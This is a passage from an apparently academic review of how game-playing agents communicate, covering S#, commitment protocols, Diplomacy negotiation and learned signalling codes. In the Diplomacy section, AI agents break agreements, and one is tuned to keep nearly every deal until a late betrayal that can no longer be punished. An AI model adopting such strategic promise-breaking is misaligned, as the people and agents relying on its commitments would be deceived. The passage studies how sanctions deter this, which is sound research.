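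S# remedies this by listening less often the more its partner fails to carry out its own proposals. When S# does not listen, it can choose from every expert again, including the one that always defects. A partner that keeps its promises can still steer S# towards a plan.

Oudah and colleagues handled the same problem differently in EEE#, a sister algorithm that has the same experts and produces its phrases in the same way, but usually follows the expert with the highest estimated payoff. If a proposal matches an expert, EEE# mixes the payoff that the proposal promises with the payoff the expert has delivered:

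estimate = *w* × promised payoff + (1 − *w*) × payoff so far, where *w* = 1/(1 + κ/9)

The number κ is how many rounds EEE# has followed that expert. At first *w* is 1, so only the promise counts. After nine rounds the promise and the experience count equally. If the partner promises cooperation worth 3 and the follower always earns 0, the estimate is 3*w*, which takes 18 rounds to fall to the 1 per round that EEE# could guarantee by defecting. This is slow for a 50-round game, although EEE# may try other experts in the meantime. The formula needs no separate record of broken promises, because the payoffs already reflect them.

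### When S# stops talking

S# also talks less when its partner repeatedly ignores its proposals. Crandall and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that honest messages reveal what S# is about to do, which a hostile partner can exploit. In Chicken, for example, a partner who hears that S# will swerve can drive on and collect 5 without risking a crash. The second is that people use silence to punish and to show displeasure, so a partner may understand it that way.

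Oudah and colleagues report that EEE# speaks with probability 1 − 0.1*b*, where *b* is the number of times the partner has not followed a proposal. The probability falls to 0.7 after three such refusals and 0.1 after nine, and a separate formula covers higher counts. The researchers introduce the rule as working "like S#", so S# probably behaves much the same.

One drawback is that *b* never falls. A partner who refuses five early proposals and then cooperates for 30 rounds still has only an even chance of hearing from EEE# in any round. Silence removes the explanations as well as the offers. If S# punishes such a partner while silent, the partner must again guess what the defections mean.

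### Games with many moves

In a game with several moves per round, a plan is a long set of instructions for what each player should do in each situation, which would be tedious to read at the start of every round. S# therefore describes plans by how they divide the payoffs. It calls a plan "fair" or "cooperative" if the players earn similar amounts, and otherwise says that "I" or "you" get the higher payoff. The partner has to work out the moves. The rest of S#'s speech works as it does in simple games, because complaints, threats and forgiveness do not mention particular actions.

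S# also has to interpret these labels when its partner uses them. Crandall and colleagues suggest that it can take "fair" and "cooperative" to mean plans with payoffs similar to those of the Nash bargaining solution, which is how they define mutual cooperation.

The block-sharing game shows how this could go wrong. An even split of the blocks earns each player 18 points, while taking turns with the best set earns each an average of 25. A person might well call the even split the fair plan, but S# can never use the phrase that way, because for every weighting of the two players' payoffs, one of the lopsided outcomes beats the even split. When S# proposes a fair plan in this game, the plan is to take turns, and a partner who expects 18 points may mistake the first lopsided round for a betrayal.

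The user study of this game used S#-, an early version of S# that sends phrases but does not respond to them. The study therefore shows whether people could follow the vague descriptions, but not whether S# could correctly interpret descriptions that people sent.

### How much is hard-coded

Cao and colleagues objected both to the predefined speech acts and to their "deterministically hard-coded" effects.

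The claim about the speech acts is correct. The designers chose the 19 phrases and the events that produce them, and only the details of an offer come from the game. The article in Science reports that the computers "had to learn the meaning of these phrases" as they played, but the published method contradicts this. S# uses general rules to link events to phrases, and the filter has a built-in interpretation of what a proposal is.

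The phrases S# sends have no effect on its own actions. The current expert determines both the action and the words, which is why the two usually agree. BYU News quotes a description of the algorithm as "programmed to not lie", which is a reasonable summary if it isn't taken as a guarantee. S# may propose that the players "always" cooperate, but it reconsiders its choice of expert every few rounds, and the rules of the game don't bind it to the proposal. Crandall and colleagues say that it "typically" carries out the plans it proposes.

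Whether and how a phrase affects S#'s behaviour depends on what has happened in the game so far. In the example with three trigger strategies, the proposal to cooperate had no effect when the aspiration level was 4 but determined S#'s choice when it was 2.968. The same proposal might have no effect at any level if it came from a partner with a long record of broken promises. S# also chooses at random when several experts match. People wrote all of these rules, but they did not specify which response a given proposal would get.

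S# still doesn't answer the question that Cao and colleagues asked. It can learn which expert should speak, and it adjusts how often it speaks, but it never learns whether a phrase works. If threats made most people less cooperative, S# would still use the same threat with each new partner, whereas an agent trained by reinforcement learning could learn that it earned more without one.

The designers also specified both how S# sends messages and how it interprets them. When one copy of S# offers mutual cooperation, the other can already match the offer to its own experts, and its partner will usually act as it offered. Two agents that start with meaningless symbols lack this advantage. The sender gains nothing from informative symbols if the listener ignores them, and the listener gains nothing from attending to uninformative ones.

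## What the experiments with S# showed

S# is S++ with messages added, so experiments comparing the two can show how much of the cooperation comes from the messages and how much from the underlying strategies. Crandall and colleagues first tested S++ against other algorithms, then with people, and then added the messages.

### S++ against other algorithms

The researchers had S++ and 24 other algorithms play one another in two-player games in which each player had two actions. There are 144 such games if both players rank the four outcomes without ties, and the tournament covered all of them, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. In a quarter of the games, both players have the same favourite outcome, so the tournament tested general skill at repeated games and not only the ability to cooperate.

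The games lasted 100, 1,000 or 50,000 rounds, and the researchers ranked the algorithms on six measures at each length. These included an algorithm's average payoff across all partners, its worst relative result, and how common it became in a simulated population where successful algorithms spread over 10,000 generations. S++ came first in 15 of the 18 rankings and second in the other three. Its average rank was 1.2, compared with 3.7 for the runner-up, an algorithm called Manipulator.

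Most of the other algorithms did well only in some conditions. Bully, which keeps demanding the larger share, took two of the three first places that S++ missed. Both were in the longest games, but Bully ranked 20th in those games when algorithms were compared by their worst result. Generous tit-for-tat does well in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not consistently in other games, and its average rank was 15.3. M-Qubed, which learns from experience instead of computing plans, ranked 20th on average payoff after 1,000 rounds and 4th after 50,000.

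The field also included versions of S++ and of two rival selection rules, EEE and Exp3, with a simpler set of experts. Their average ranks give a rough idea of what each part of the algorithm contributes:

| Selection rule | Full set of experts | Simple experts |
|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1.2 | 6.1 |
| EEE | 9.1 | 15.7 |
| Exp3 | 17.2 | 20.9 |

Better experts helped under every rule, but S++ with the simple experts still ranked above EEE with the full set. S, which lacks the pruning step of S++, averaged 6.4, so pruning probably explains much of the lead.

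An algorithm's rank depends on which others it is compared with, and the designers of S++ chose the algorithms in this comparison. They included none that, like LOLA, anticipates how its partner will learn.

When an algorithm plays with people, how fast it learns matters more than its rank. *Learning to Interact with a Human Partner* (Oudah, Babushkin and colleagues, 2015) compared several learning algorithms in a Prisoner's Dilemma where each played a copy of itself. Fictitious play and a model-based learner quickly learned to defect. The reinforcement learners M-Qubed and Sarsa usually learned to cooperate, but needed thousands of rounds. Only S++ learned to cooperate fast enough for a person to wait for it.

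### People and S++ without messages

The first user study paired people with each other, with S++ and with a model-based learner in four games of at least 50 rounds, without letting any player send messages. People and S++ played the Nash bargaining solution in fewer than 30% of rounds, but according to the preprint by Crandall and colleagues, S++ cooperated with people as often as people cooperated with each other.

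The 2015 study found the same in games with several moves per round. Twenty-four people played each other, twelve played S++, and twelve played the regret minimiser CFR. One game was a maze in which two players start in opposite corners and must pass through one of four gates. If both use the second-best gate, they earn 16 points each. If only one takes the best gate, that player earns 22 and the other earns 0. If both try for it, they earn 7 each. In the last few of 54 rounds, people, S++ and CFR all averaged about 10 points. In the block-sharing game, none came close to the average of 25 that players get by taking turns with the best set.

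Two copies of S++ often find such arrangements without communicating, but S++ can't find them with a person. Whiting, Gautam and colleagues (2020) investigated why in *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, using the block-sharing game, this time with 15 rounds and real money. Ten pairs of people played at a table with blinders that hid their faces from each other, and they were not allowed to communicate. Most pairs settled on a modest, even split, and none took turns with the best set.

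Taking turns has a higher payoff but is riskier, because a player who gives up the best set now cannot be sure of getting it next time. The partner may also see the gesture as weakness. The even split doesn't require this trust. By contrast, pairs of S# without messages often took turns and almost never settled on the even split.

This difference follows from the high starting aspiration level, which rules out the even split until the more profitable plans have failed. In the early rounds S# therefore tries either to bully its partner or to take turns, while a cautious person looks for something safe. (The version in this study started with a best reply to its partner, which could produce an even split in the first round or two.) Whiting and colleagues found that people and S# frequently failed to cooperate without communication, and they attribute this partly to the mismatch. An algorithm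 can thus cooperate very well with its own copies because they take the same risks.

### People and S# with messages

The three user studies of the S# project involved 220 participants and 472 repeated games. In the last study, 66 volunteers played Chicken, the Alternator Game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with each other and with S#. The interface hid who the partner was, and in some conditions the players could send messages.

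Talk doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. It also helped both kinds of pair start cooperating sooner. Crandall and colleagues measured this by the number of rounds a pair needed to reach two cooperative rounds in a row.

S# sent significantly more threats and hateful messages than people did, while people sent more praise. But participants' ratings of their partner's intelligence, the clarity of its intentions and the usefulness of its messages did not differ significantly between S# and people. Participants also thought S# was human about as often as they thought other people were.

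In the block-sharing game, the researchers used S#-, the early version that sent messages but ignored those it received. Talking substantially raised its payoffs with people, as it did for people playing each other. Similarly, the 2015 study reports that a talking version of S++ learned to collaborate with people nearly as well as people did with each other, in both the maze and the block-sharing game. The two publications come from the same group and probably describe some of the same experiments, so they support each other less than two independent studies would.

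People played five different games with S# or its early version. Each game had two players, who knew both sides' payoffs and could see every action. Because S++ had succeeded across the 144 small games, Crandall and colleagues had "some confidence" that the results would carry over to other games of this type. They left games with more players, hidden information or changing payoffs to future work. Hidden information would be a particular problem for S#, which has to detect when its partner has departed from a plan and whether the partner gained by it.

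The partner's hidden identity matters too. Whiting and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people were less inclined to cooperate with machines than with other people in Prisoner's Dilemmas, and more likely to lie and cheat when they believed their partner was a machine. The doubling in the last study applies to people who did not know what they were playing with, so S# might well do worse with the same strategies and phrases if it announced that it was a machine.

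### What messages add between two machines

These doubts about human attitudes don't apply when S# plays a copy of itself. The researchers ran 50 trials of each of the three games with pairs of machines. Two copies of S++, playing without messages, cooperated about as often as two people who could talk. Pairs of S# that exchanged messages cooperated far more consistently than pairs of people.

Strategy alone was therefore enough to match humans who could talk, and talk accounts for S#'s lead over them. This makes the human rate too low a standard for Cao and colleagues' question. A fair test would compare two learners with S++ when they are silent and with S# when they can talk.

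Crandall and colleagues report that when S# played with a copy of itself, generating messages and responding to them both helped. Neither is much use without the other in self-play. Since S# responds only to the plans its partner proposes, the threats, praise and gloating should have no effect on play between two copies, so the gain must come entirely from the proposals.

The messages work by reducing the role of chance, as in the earlier example where a proposal made the switch to the fair plan certain. Two silent copies may each try several plans before they happen to choose compatible ones, and meanwhile each may punish the other for not following its current plan. So although the designers wrote 19 speech acts, two machines could probably get most of the benefit from a handful of symbols that name plans, a much smaller set for a learning algorithm to discover.

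In the block-sharing game, Whiting and colleagues ran 40 pairings of two copies of S# with messages and 40 without. Messages again led to more cooperation and higher payoffs. Without them, the most common problem seems to have been bullying, in which one copy kept taking the best set. Even then, the pairs often resolved this. In one pairing, the second copy dominated for two rounds, the two fought in the third, and they took turns for the remaining twelve.

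### Which messages matter to people

People, unlike S#, can respond to a threat or an apology. In 2018, Oudah and colleagues tested the effect of such phrases by giving the same strategies different personas. Ninety-six people each played four games of 50 rounds, facing a different persona in each game. Half were paired with S# and half with EEE#, a related but more lenient algorithm. Three of the games came from the last S# study. The fourth, Endless, has no stable outcome in a single round, because whatever the two players do, one of them would gain by switching.

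Oudah and colleagues found that Thumper, the silent persona, earned less and got less cooperation from its partners than any of the talking personas, including Biff, which called people things like "pus-brain". Carnegie and Spock performed about equally well, so warmth made little difference as long as the algorithm was not insulting.

"Cooperation" has a narrower meaning here than in the S# studies. A partner cooperates if its action gives the algorithm the highest payoff it can get, given the algorithm's own action. In Chicken, a person who swerves while S# drives on counts as cooperating. The measure therefore captures the algorithm's influence over its partner, whether or not the partner benefits.

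When a person exploited it, S# defected in response 76% of the time, while EEE# did so only 27% of the time. S# earned more than EEE# with each of the talking personas, but people earned more with EEE#, because it often didn't punish them for exploiting it. People still rated the Carnegie and Spock versions of S# as highly as those of EEE#. This suggests that an algorithm that explains its punishments can be strict without becoming unpopular.

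A second study, with 48 people, compared the full Carnegie version of S# with three versions that could neither describe a plan nor understand one. The full version did best on every measure, including how much people liked it and wanted to play with it again. The stripped-down Carnegie could still be polite, but its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of a stripped-down Thumper, which neither spoke nor understood messages and so was in effect S++. The large gain came from being able to talk about plans, though a study of this size could miss a small effect of politeness.

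Since these versions lost both abilities at once, the second study cannot separate the effect of making proposals from that of understanding them. The other experiments suggest that making proposals matters more with people. S#-, which could speak but not listen, did much better than it did in silence. Thumper could only listen, and it did worse than every persona that spoke. However, these results come from different games and measures, and none of these studies compared S# with S#- directly.

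This is roughly what one would expect, because a person who hears a clear offer can accept it, even if the algorithm would have ignored a counter-offer.

### Why people did worse than S#

Crandall and colleagues traced the gap between human pairs and pairs of S# to two human habits. Many people broke off cooperation once it had begun, and a sizeable share broke some of their promises. S# rarely did either. Breaking off cooperation nearly always lowered the payoff of the player who did it.

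The researchers then estimated that human pairs could have cooperated nearly as often as pairs of S# if everyone had been loyal and honest. A loyal player always keeps cooperating once the pair has established mutual cooperation, and an honest player does what they said they would do.

This estimate assumes that people would otherwise have behaved the same. For loyalty, the result follows mostly from the definition. Suppose two people start cooperating in round 10 of a 50-round game and stop in round 20. If both had been loyal, they would have kept cooperating until the end, so the calculation measures how much cooperation such pairs lost by stopping.

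The assumption is harder to accept for honesty. People who knew they would have to keep every promise might make fewer of them, or offer less generous terms. Their partners would also react differently to promises they could rely on, perhaps by cooperating sooner or by taking advantage. The analysis therefore shows where human pairs did worse, but not how honest people would play.

A master's thesis from the same group, *Learn to Collaborate with Humans* (Chenlinangjia, 2015), found a similar pattern. The most successful players opened with fair proposals and kept to them, while the least successful did not carry out theirs. This is only a correlation, and some players may have broken their proposals because their partner had just defected.

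Loyalty and honesty come from different parts of S#. S++, the version without signalling, is just as loyal, which helps explain why pairs of machines did so well without communicating. Honesty depends on the link between what S# says and what it does, and machines that learn their own protocol would have to develop that link without a designer to build it in.

Another reason not to read the results as a win for machines is that people in the last S# study could communicate only through a screen, using the algorithm's own list of phrases. Whiting and colleagues let ten pairs of people speak freely, face to face, in the block-sharing game. At least four of these pairs took turns taking the best set from the first round to the last. Pairs of S# took somewhat longer than people to settle into a steady pattern of play, and earned less in the early rounds.

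The players who could speak freely earned an average of $1.08 per round, compared with $0.67 for the pairs who could not communicate. They used speech partly as S# does, to agree on a plan and to threaten. In one pair, the first player realised that choosing first allowed him to take the best set every time, and did so for several rounds. His partner wondered aloud whether to retaliate, then did so in round 6, which left both without a valid set. From round 7 on, they took turns.

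But people also used conversation to work out the best plan, which S# calculates before the game begins. They did not always find it. In another pair, one player proposed taking turns with the red and blue blocks, which yields less than taking turns with the best set. The other agreed without checking the arithmetic, and they kept to the inferior plan for the whole game.

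## Other designed protocols, and how firmly they tie words to actions

Designed protocols differ in how much a message constrains the sender's later behaviour. Some messages only inform, leaving the sender free to act as it likes. Others record an obligation, so anyone who can see the record can tell whether the sender has met it. Under the most restrictive protocols, an agent that has agreed to something can no longer take certain actions, or can no longer profit from them.

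S# is close to the informing end, because nothing binds it to its offers. It privately records its partner's broken promises, but the partner owes nothing for breaking one. Its trigger strategies retaliate whether or not the partner ever accepted their plan.

### Contract Net: announce, bid, award

Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, described a way for a network of computers to divide up a large problem. A computer with a task to hand out becomes its manager, and the one that takes the task on becomes the contractor. In Smith's example, the network tracks vehicle traffic over a wide area. Some computers have processing power but no sensors, so they look for others that can supply them with data:

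| Message | Sender and receiver | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Node 25 to all | Signal data wanted. Bidders must have a sensor and be in area A. Bids must give the bidder's position and list its sensors. Bids close at 17:30 |
| Bid | Node 42 to node 25 | Position. Sensors S1 and S2 of one type, T1 of another |
| Award | Node 25 to node 42 | Use S1 and S2 |

Both sides choose, so no central computer has to know where everything is. Node 42 may hear several announcements, and it bids to the nearest manager because a short distance makes communication problems less likely. Node 25 compares the bids and picks a group of sensors that covers its area.

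The announcement and the bid work only by giving information. Smith calls bids "binding" only in the sense that a node cannot refuse a task it has bid for and won. If it wins several, it puts them in a queue. If a contractor fails, the manager announces the task again and gives it to another node, and the protocol has no penalty for the failure.

The protocol needs no deterrent against false bids as long as all the nodes belong to one system and have no interests of their own. If different companies owned the nodes and earned money for each contract, a node could win work by listing sensors it did not have, and nothing in the three messages would deter it.

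### Commitments: messages that create a debt

Later researchers designed protocols for programs with different owners, such as buyers and sellers. Yolum and Singh's *Flexible Protocol Specification and Execution* (2002) defines each message by how it changes the agents' commitments. A commitment C(*x*, *y*, *p*) means that a debtor *x* owes it to a creditor *y* to bring about *p*. A conditional commitment CC(*x*, *y*, *p*, *q*) means that *x* will owe *q* once *p* has happened. The debtor can create a commitment, discharge it by doing what it promised, cancel it, or delegate it to another agent. The creditor can release the debtor or assign the claim to another agent.

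"Commitment" has a weaker meaning here than in game theory, where it usually rules out backing out. These debtors can still break their commitments, but everyone with access to the record can see that they have.

Chopra, Baldoni and colleagues (2025), in *Azorus*, give a set of rules for online sales that shows the whole life of such a debt. The seller's offer creates two conditional commitments: to ship the goods if the money arrives, and to refund the money if it fails to ship. Each step has a deadline, which they count in seconds. A sale of figs for 10 might go wrong as follows:

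| Second | Event | What the seller owes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The seller offers figs for 10 | Nothing yet |
| 1 | The buyer tells its bank to pay | Nothing yet |
| 2 | The bank transfers 10 to the seller | The figs, before second 7 |
| 7 | The figs have not left | A refund of at least 10, before second 9 |
| 8 | The seller refunds 10 | Nothing |

If the seller had kept the money, the refund commitment would have gone unmet as well, and the record would show two violations.

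Defining messages this way also frees agents from a fixed script. Yolum and Singh use the example of NetBill, a protocol for selling digital goods in which the merchant first sends the goods in encrypted form and later sends a receipt containing the key. The standard sequence starts with a request for a quote, but a merchant might prefer to send the goods unasked, like trial software. A fixed script would not allow this. Under commitment rules, sending the goods creates a conditional commitment to supply the receipt if the customer pays. Payment makes that commitment unconditional, and sending the receipt fulfils it. In the Azorus example, six types of message allow 658 complete sequences of sending and receiving.

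### Beliefs or public commitments?

These protocols were partly a reaction to earlier standards, which defined messages by the sender's state of mind. The best known are KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) and a language from the standards body FIPA (Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents). In these standards, informing another agent that a road is blocked means, roughly, believing that it is blocked and intending the other agent to believe it too.

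Singh (1999) objected that nobody can uniformly determine the beliefs and intentions of agents built by different people in different ways. One program may store a list of statements labelled "beliefs", while another has only a table of numbers. If a sender reports that a road is blocked and it turns out to be clear, an observer cannot tell whether the sender broke the rules or made an honest mistake. Singh proposed basing meaning on social commitments instead, because these depend on what agents have said and done in public.

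This side largely prevailed among specialists. In *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2013), nine researchers set out their disagreements but broadly agreed on three points: meaning in open systems must rest on social concepts, FIPA's definitions do not suit such systems, and commitment is an important concept for defining meaning in them. Several of the nine had developed commitment-based methods, so their agreement is less impressive than it might look.

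It was not complete, either. Two of the nine, Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis, argued that social commitment alone is not enough. An offer translates easily into a commitment to act, but it is harder to say what a sender is committed to after stating that a road is blocked. Amgoud, Maudet and Parsons, in *An Argumentation-based Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, found both approaches lacking in verifiability and flexibility, and proposed combining a layer of commitments with a layer of argument-based reasoning.

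Public records also have a practical weakness, because messages take time to arrive and may cross. If a merchant withdraws an offer while the customer's payment is in transit, the customer may conclude that the merchant owes the goods, while the merchant concludes that it owes nothing. Amit Chopra, one of the nine, had worked on rules to prevent such mismatches. In Azorus, each agent infers the state of its debts from the messages it has seen, without a central record.

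S# is usually sincere by the belief-based standard, because its phrases describe its internal state, such as which expert it is following. But a partner can check only whether its actions match its words. The same would be true of a trained neural network, whose "beliefs" are even harder to find, so public behaviour is the more useful standard for comparing designed and learned protocols.

### Agreements in Diplomacy

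An agent can still profit from breaking a promise even if the breach is recorded. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, measured how much agents gain from breaking their agreements and how far punishment reduces that gain. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. They negotiate and then move simultaneously. One player's armies can support another's, so players who form alliances do better than those who don't, but the rules don't enforce agreements.

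The researchers took agents that already played well without talking, having learned from human games and then by reinforcement learning. They added one of two designed protocols:

- Under Mutual Proposal, the only possible agreement is peace. Two players agree to it if each proposes it to the other, and both must then keep out of each other's occupied provinces and supply centres, the territories that count towards winning.
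- Under Propose-Choose, each player can send every other player one proposal that fixes all of both players' moves for the next turn. Each then picks a single proposal from those it has sent or received, and two players have a deal if they pick the same one.

An agent judges a proposal by simulating the next turn many times with and without it, and estimating each player's chance of winning from the results. It looks for deals with a high Nash bargaining score, which multiplies the two players' gains. The S# studies use the same score to define mutual cooperation, but they measure gains from the maximin value, while this agent measures them from what each player would expect without a deal. Suppose two players each have a 15% chance of winning without a deal. A deal that raises both to 20% scores 5 × 5 = 25. One that raises them to 27% and 16% scores only 12 × 1 = 12, although it adds more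 in total.

The researchers first made agreements binding by setting the probability of every forbidden move to zero once an agent had agreed to a contract. Agents that could negotiate won up to 56% more often than silent ones under Mutual Proposal, and up to 2.49 times as often under Propose-Choose. The advantage grew with the number of agents that could negotiate. Agreeing on exact moves probably helps more than agreeing to peace because a joint attack works only if both players' orders fit together.

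The researchers then made the same contracts breakable. One agent, the Simple Deviator, agreed to contracts and ignored them when it moved. Another, the Conditional Deviator, chose the move that would be best if its partner kept the agreement. Both beat the agents that always kept their agreements, whose earlier success had depended on the assumption that deals would hold. The Conditional Deviator won two to three times as often as those agents.

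Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. Some agents refused all further deals with anyone who had broken one, which greatly reduced the deviators' advantage and in some cases reversed it. Others, the Sanctioning Agents, went after the offender for the rest of the game. Instead of maximising their own chance of winning, they maximised

*V*ᵢ − α*V*ⱼ

where *V*ᵢ is the sanctioner's chance, *V*ⱼ is the offender's, and α is how much weight the sanctioner gives to the punishment. The researchers set α to 1. Suppose one move leaves the sanctioner with a 20% chance and the offender with 25%, while another leaves them with 17% and 15%. The scores are −5 and 2, so the sanctioner gives up three percentage points to take ten from the offender. When most players behaved like this, Conditional Deviators won much less often than the sanctioners. S#, by contrast, punishes only for a limited time.

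The researchers also built a cleverer deviator, which kept every agreement until breaking one offered a large enough gain and the other players were too weak to retaliate. They tuned these two thresholds against six Sanctioning Agents, playing over 40,000 games for each setting. The best version kept 99.8% of its agreements under Mutual Proposal and 99.7% under Propose-Choose. It won 1.7% more often than the sanctioners under Mutual Proposal and 1.0% more often under Propose-Choose. These are relative differences, and in a seven-player game they amount to about a quarter of a percentage point or less.

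When this agent broke an agreement, it did so on average at turn 82 of 101, or turn 93 of 110 under Propose-Choose. It won just over half of those games. By that stage the threat of punishment was mostly gone, as in the last round of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Kramár and colleagues note that human players also sometimes keep their promises until a decisive betrayal late in the game.

Punishment therefore made the agents almost entirely truthful, but this truthfulness may not last if the punishers can learn too. Sanctioning reduces an agent's own reward, so it might do better by leaving the task to others. If enough agents did so, they would again gain by breaking agreements. The researchers describe a population of sanctioners as only near an equilibrium. They suggest that playing repeatedly against the same opponents, or keeping track of reputations, might help keep the population honest.

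### Contracts that enforce themselves

In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) removed the need for punishment by letting reinforcement learners sign contracts that the environment enforces. One agent proposes a contract, and the others accept or refuse. The contract lists conditions under which reward automatically moves from one agent to another.

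In the 0-1-3-5 Prisoner's Dilemma, for instance, a contract could make anyone who defects pay the partner 2.5:

| First player, second player | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Cooperates, defects | 0, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Defects, cooperates | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If both defect, the two payments cancel out. Against a cooperator, cooperating now earns 3 and defecting earns 2.5. Against a defector, cooperating earns 2.5 and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better either way. Both players should also want to sign, because they would earn 1 each without the contract and 3 each with it. Any payment above 2 works in this game. In the researchers' own version of the dilemma, where defecting is less tempting, 1.5 is enough.

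An agent cannot break such a contract. It may still defect, but it must then make the payment it agreed to. The binding agreements in Diplomacy instead removed the forbidden moves altogether. In some other studies, agents can reward a partner's cooperation with a gift, but nothing obliges them to give one.

The researchers proved that if agents can observe everything in the game and have a rich enough set of contracts to choose from, their total reward is as high as possible in every equilibrium where their plans remain rational at each stage. The result does not guarantee a fair split. An agent that can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer may be able to keep nearly all of the gain, which would be a poor outcome by the standard of the Nash bargaining solution.

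They also tested contracts in two well-known games that resemble shared-resource problems. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, but cleaning earns nothing. In Harvest, the fewer apples are left, the more slowly they grow back, so agents ruin the orchard if each picks as many as it can. Contracts can pay agents for cleaning, or charge them for picking where apples are scarce. Learners that could sign contracts earned more as a group than self-interested learners without them.

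Enforcement adds two things that cheap talk lacks. It makes a promise credible even in a single round, or in the last of many, because an agent no longer gains by breaking it. It also gives the message an effect that does not depend on the listener. Signing changes the payoffs from the first training game, before either agent has learned what a signature does.

These agents therefore learn when to sign but not what signing means. They also need an outside authority that can observe whether the conditions have been met and transfer the rewards. This may be easy in a simulated orchard but hard between two companies' programs.

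### What design buys and what it costs

The strongest reason to design a protocol is that participants can use it without having dealt with each other before. A new computer can join a Contract Net by listening to announcements and submitting bids, because it is already programmed with the message format. A buyer can hold a seller to an offer without inspecting the seller's program. People who had never interacted with S# could understand its offers, and they cooperated more as a result. A published protocol also lets engineers work out in advance what a message will do, and find out afterwards which agent failed to comply.

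But even with a general format, people must do much of the design work for each new use. Smith wrote that specifying what goes into the messages for a particular problem "remains the difficult task of the user". Christoffersen and colleagues also had to write the set of possible contracts by hand for each game. S# needs less of this work because it computes its plans from the payoffs, and language models may take over some of it elsewhere. These design choices affect how much agents gain. In Diplomacy, the same playing agents gained far more from exchanging exact moves than from agreeing on peace, and Kramár and colleagues think that another type of agreement might have made Mutual Proposal more valuable.

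A protocol can also fail when its designer assumes too much. Contract Net relies on honest bids, and S# relies on knowing both players' payoffs and seeing every action. The Diplomacy negotiators won easily while contracts were binding, but lost to agents that ignored the contracts. Making the negotiators punish cheating fixed this, but only because the designers knew what kind of cheating to expect. Even then, tuning two numbers was enough to produce an agent that found the moments when the punishment no longer worked.

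## How agents learn a signalling code from reward

A program that learns end to end has only its reward to guide it, both in the symbols it sends and in the moves it makes. The designers of S# settled most of these matters before the first round:

| What signalling needs | Where S# gets it | What a learner must discover |
|---|---|---|
| Message meanings | A fixed list of speech acts | A use for symbols that mean nothing at first |
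| A link between words and actions | One expert produces both | That it pays to send symbols that predict its actions |
| A response to messages | A filter that matches proposals to experts | That some symbols are worth acting on |
| Candidate plans | A calculation from both players' payoffs | Good joint behaviour, by trial and error |
| Punishment | A rule that cancels the gain from defecting | That a loss now can pay off later |
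| Trust | A rule for listening less to a partner that breaks its promises | When to ignore a partner |

Most research on learned protocols begins with the first three rows. It uses tasks in which all agents receive the same reward, so no agent gains by lying. Learning is still hard, because neither side benefits from the channel until the other uses it.

### Two ways to train a speaker

Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced two methods that later studies still use.

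In the simpler method, Reinforced Inter-Agent Learning (RIAL), sending a message is treated as another action. Each agent has a neural network that estimates how much reward will follow each possible move and each possible message. The agent usually picks the options with the highest estimates, occasionally tries random ones, and then uses the reward to correct its estimates. If a symbol precedes a success, the agent becomes more likely to send it again in the same situation. But a useful message brings a reward only if the listener interprets it correctly. When the listener doesn't, the speaker learns to stop sending it.

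The other method, Differentiable Inter-Agent Learning (DIAL), connects the two networks during training. The message is then a real number that goes straight from the speaker's network into the listener's. A neural network learns by calculating how its error would change if each of its internal weights changed slightly. In DIAL this calculation continues backwards through the channel:

∂*E*/∂θ = (∂*E*/∂*m*) × (∂*m*/∂θ)

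Here *E* is the listener's error in predicting reward, *m* is the message and θ is a weight in the speaker's network. The first factor shows whether a slightly larger message would have reduced the error, and the second shows how to change the weight to produce one. DIAL adjusts the speaker according to how its message should have differed, whereas RIAL uses only the reward that followed the symbol it sent.

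The trained agents have to use discrete symbols, so DIAL adds random noise to the numbers they send as messages during training. Small differences between numbers get lost in the noise, which pushes the speaker towards two well-separated values. After training, any positive number becomes 1 and the rest become 0.

Foerster and colleagues tested RIAL and DIAL on a riddle about prisoners who visit a room one at a time and can communicate only by leaving a light on or off. They go free if one of them correctly announces that everyone has visited. With three prisoners, every version of both methods found an optimal solution within 5,000 games. With four, each agent has 4^88,572 possible policies, and RIAL agents with separate networks did no better than agents without a light. DIAL did best when all the agents used copies of one network. In another task, each agent had to tell its partner which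 handwritten digit it saw, one bit at a time. DIAL agents worked out a binary code for the digits, but RIAL agents failed to learn the task.

DIAL's advantage depends on a training procedure with access to both networks. A company training a team of robots in a simulator has that access, but two companies whose programs negotiate with each other would probably not agree to it. The correction also trains the speaker to inform the listener, which benefits both agents when they receive the same reward. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, however, it would train a speaker that is about to defect to warn its partner accurately. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that methods of this kind in effect treat several agents as a single entity. RIAL is therefore closer to the question Cao and colleagues asked, which was about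 agents with their own interests.

### Why neither side gains by going first

A small game shows why RIAL agents struggle. The speaker sees whether a fair coin has landed heads or tails and sends A or B. The listener sees only the message and guesses heads or tails. Both earn 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Let *x* be how much more often the speaker sends A after heads than after tails, and let *y* be how much more often the listener guesses heads after A than after B. Both lie between −1 and 1. Heads raises the chance of an A by *x*, and an A raises the chance that the listener guesses heads by *y*, so the listener guesses heads more often after heads than after tails by *xy*. The expected reward is therefore

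½ + ½*xy*

The agents earn 1 every time if *x* and *y* are both 1, or if both are −1, which is the mirror-image code, with A for tails and B for heads. If *y* is 0 because the listener ignores the messages, or *x* is 0 because the messages are random, the reward is ½ no matter what the other agent does. When both are 0, the pair is in a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and the listener ignores them. This outcome is stable because neither agent can gain by changing alone.

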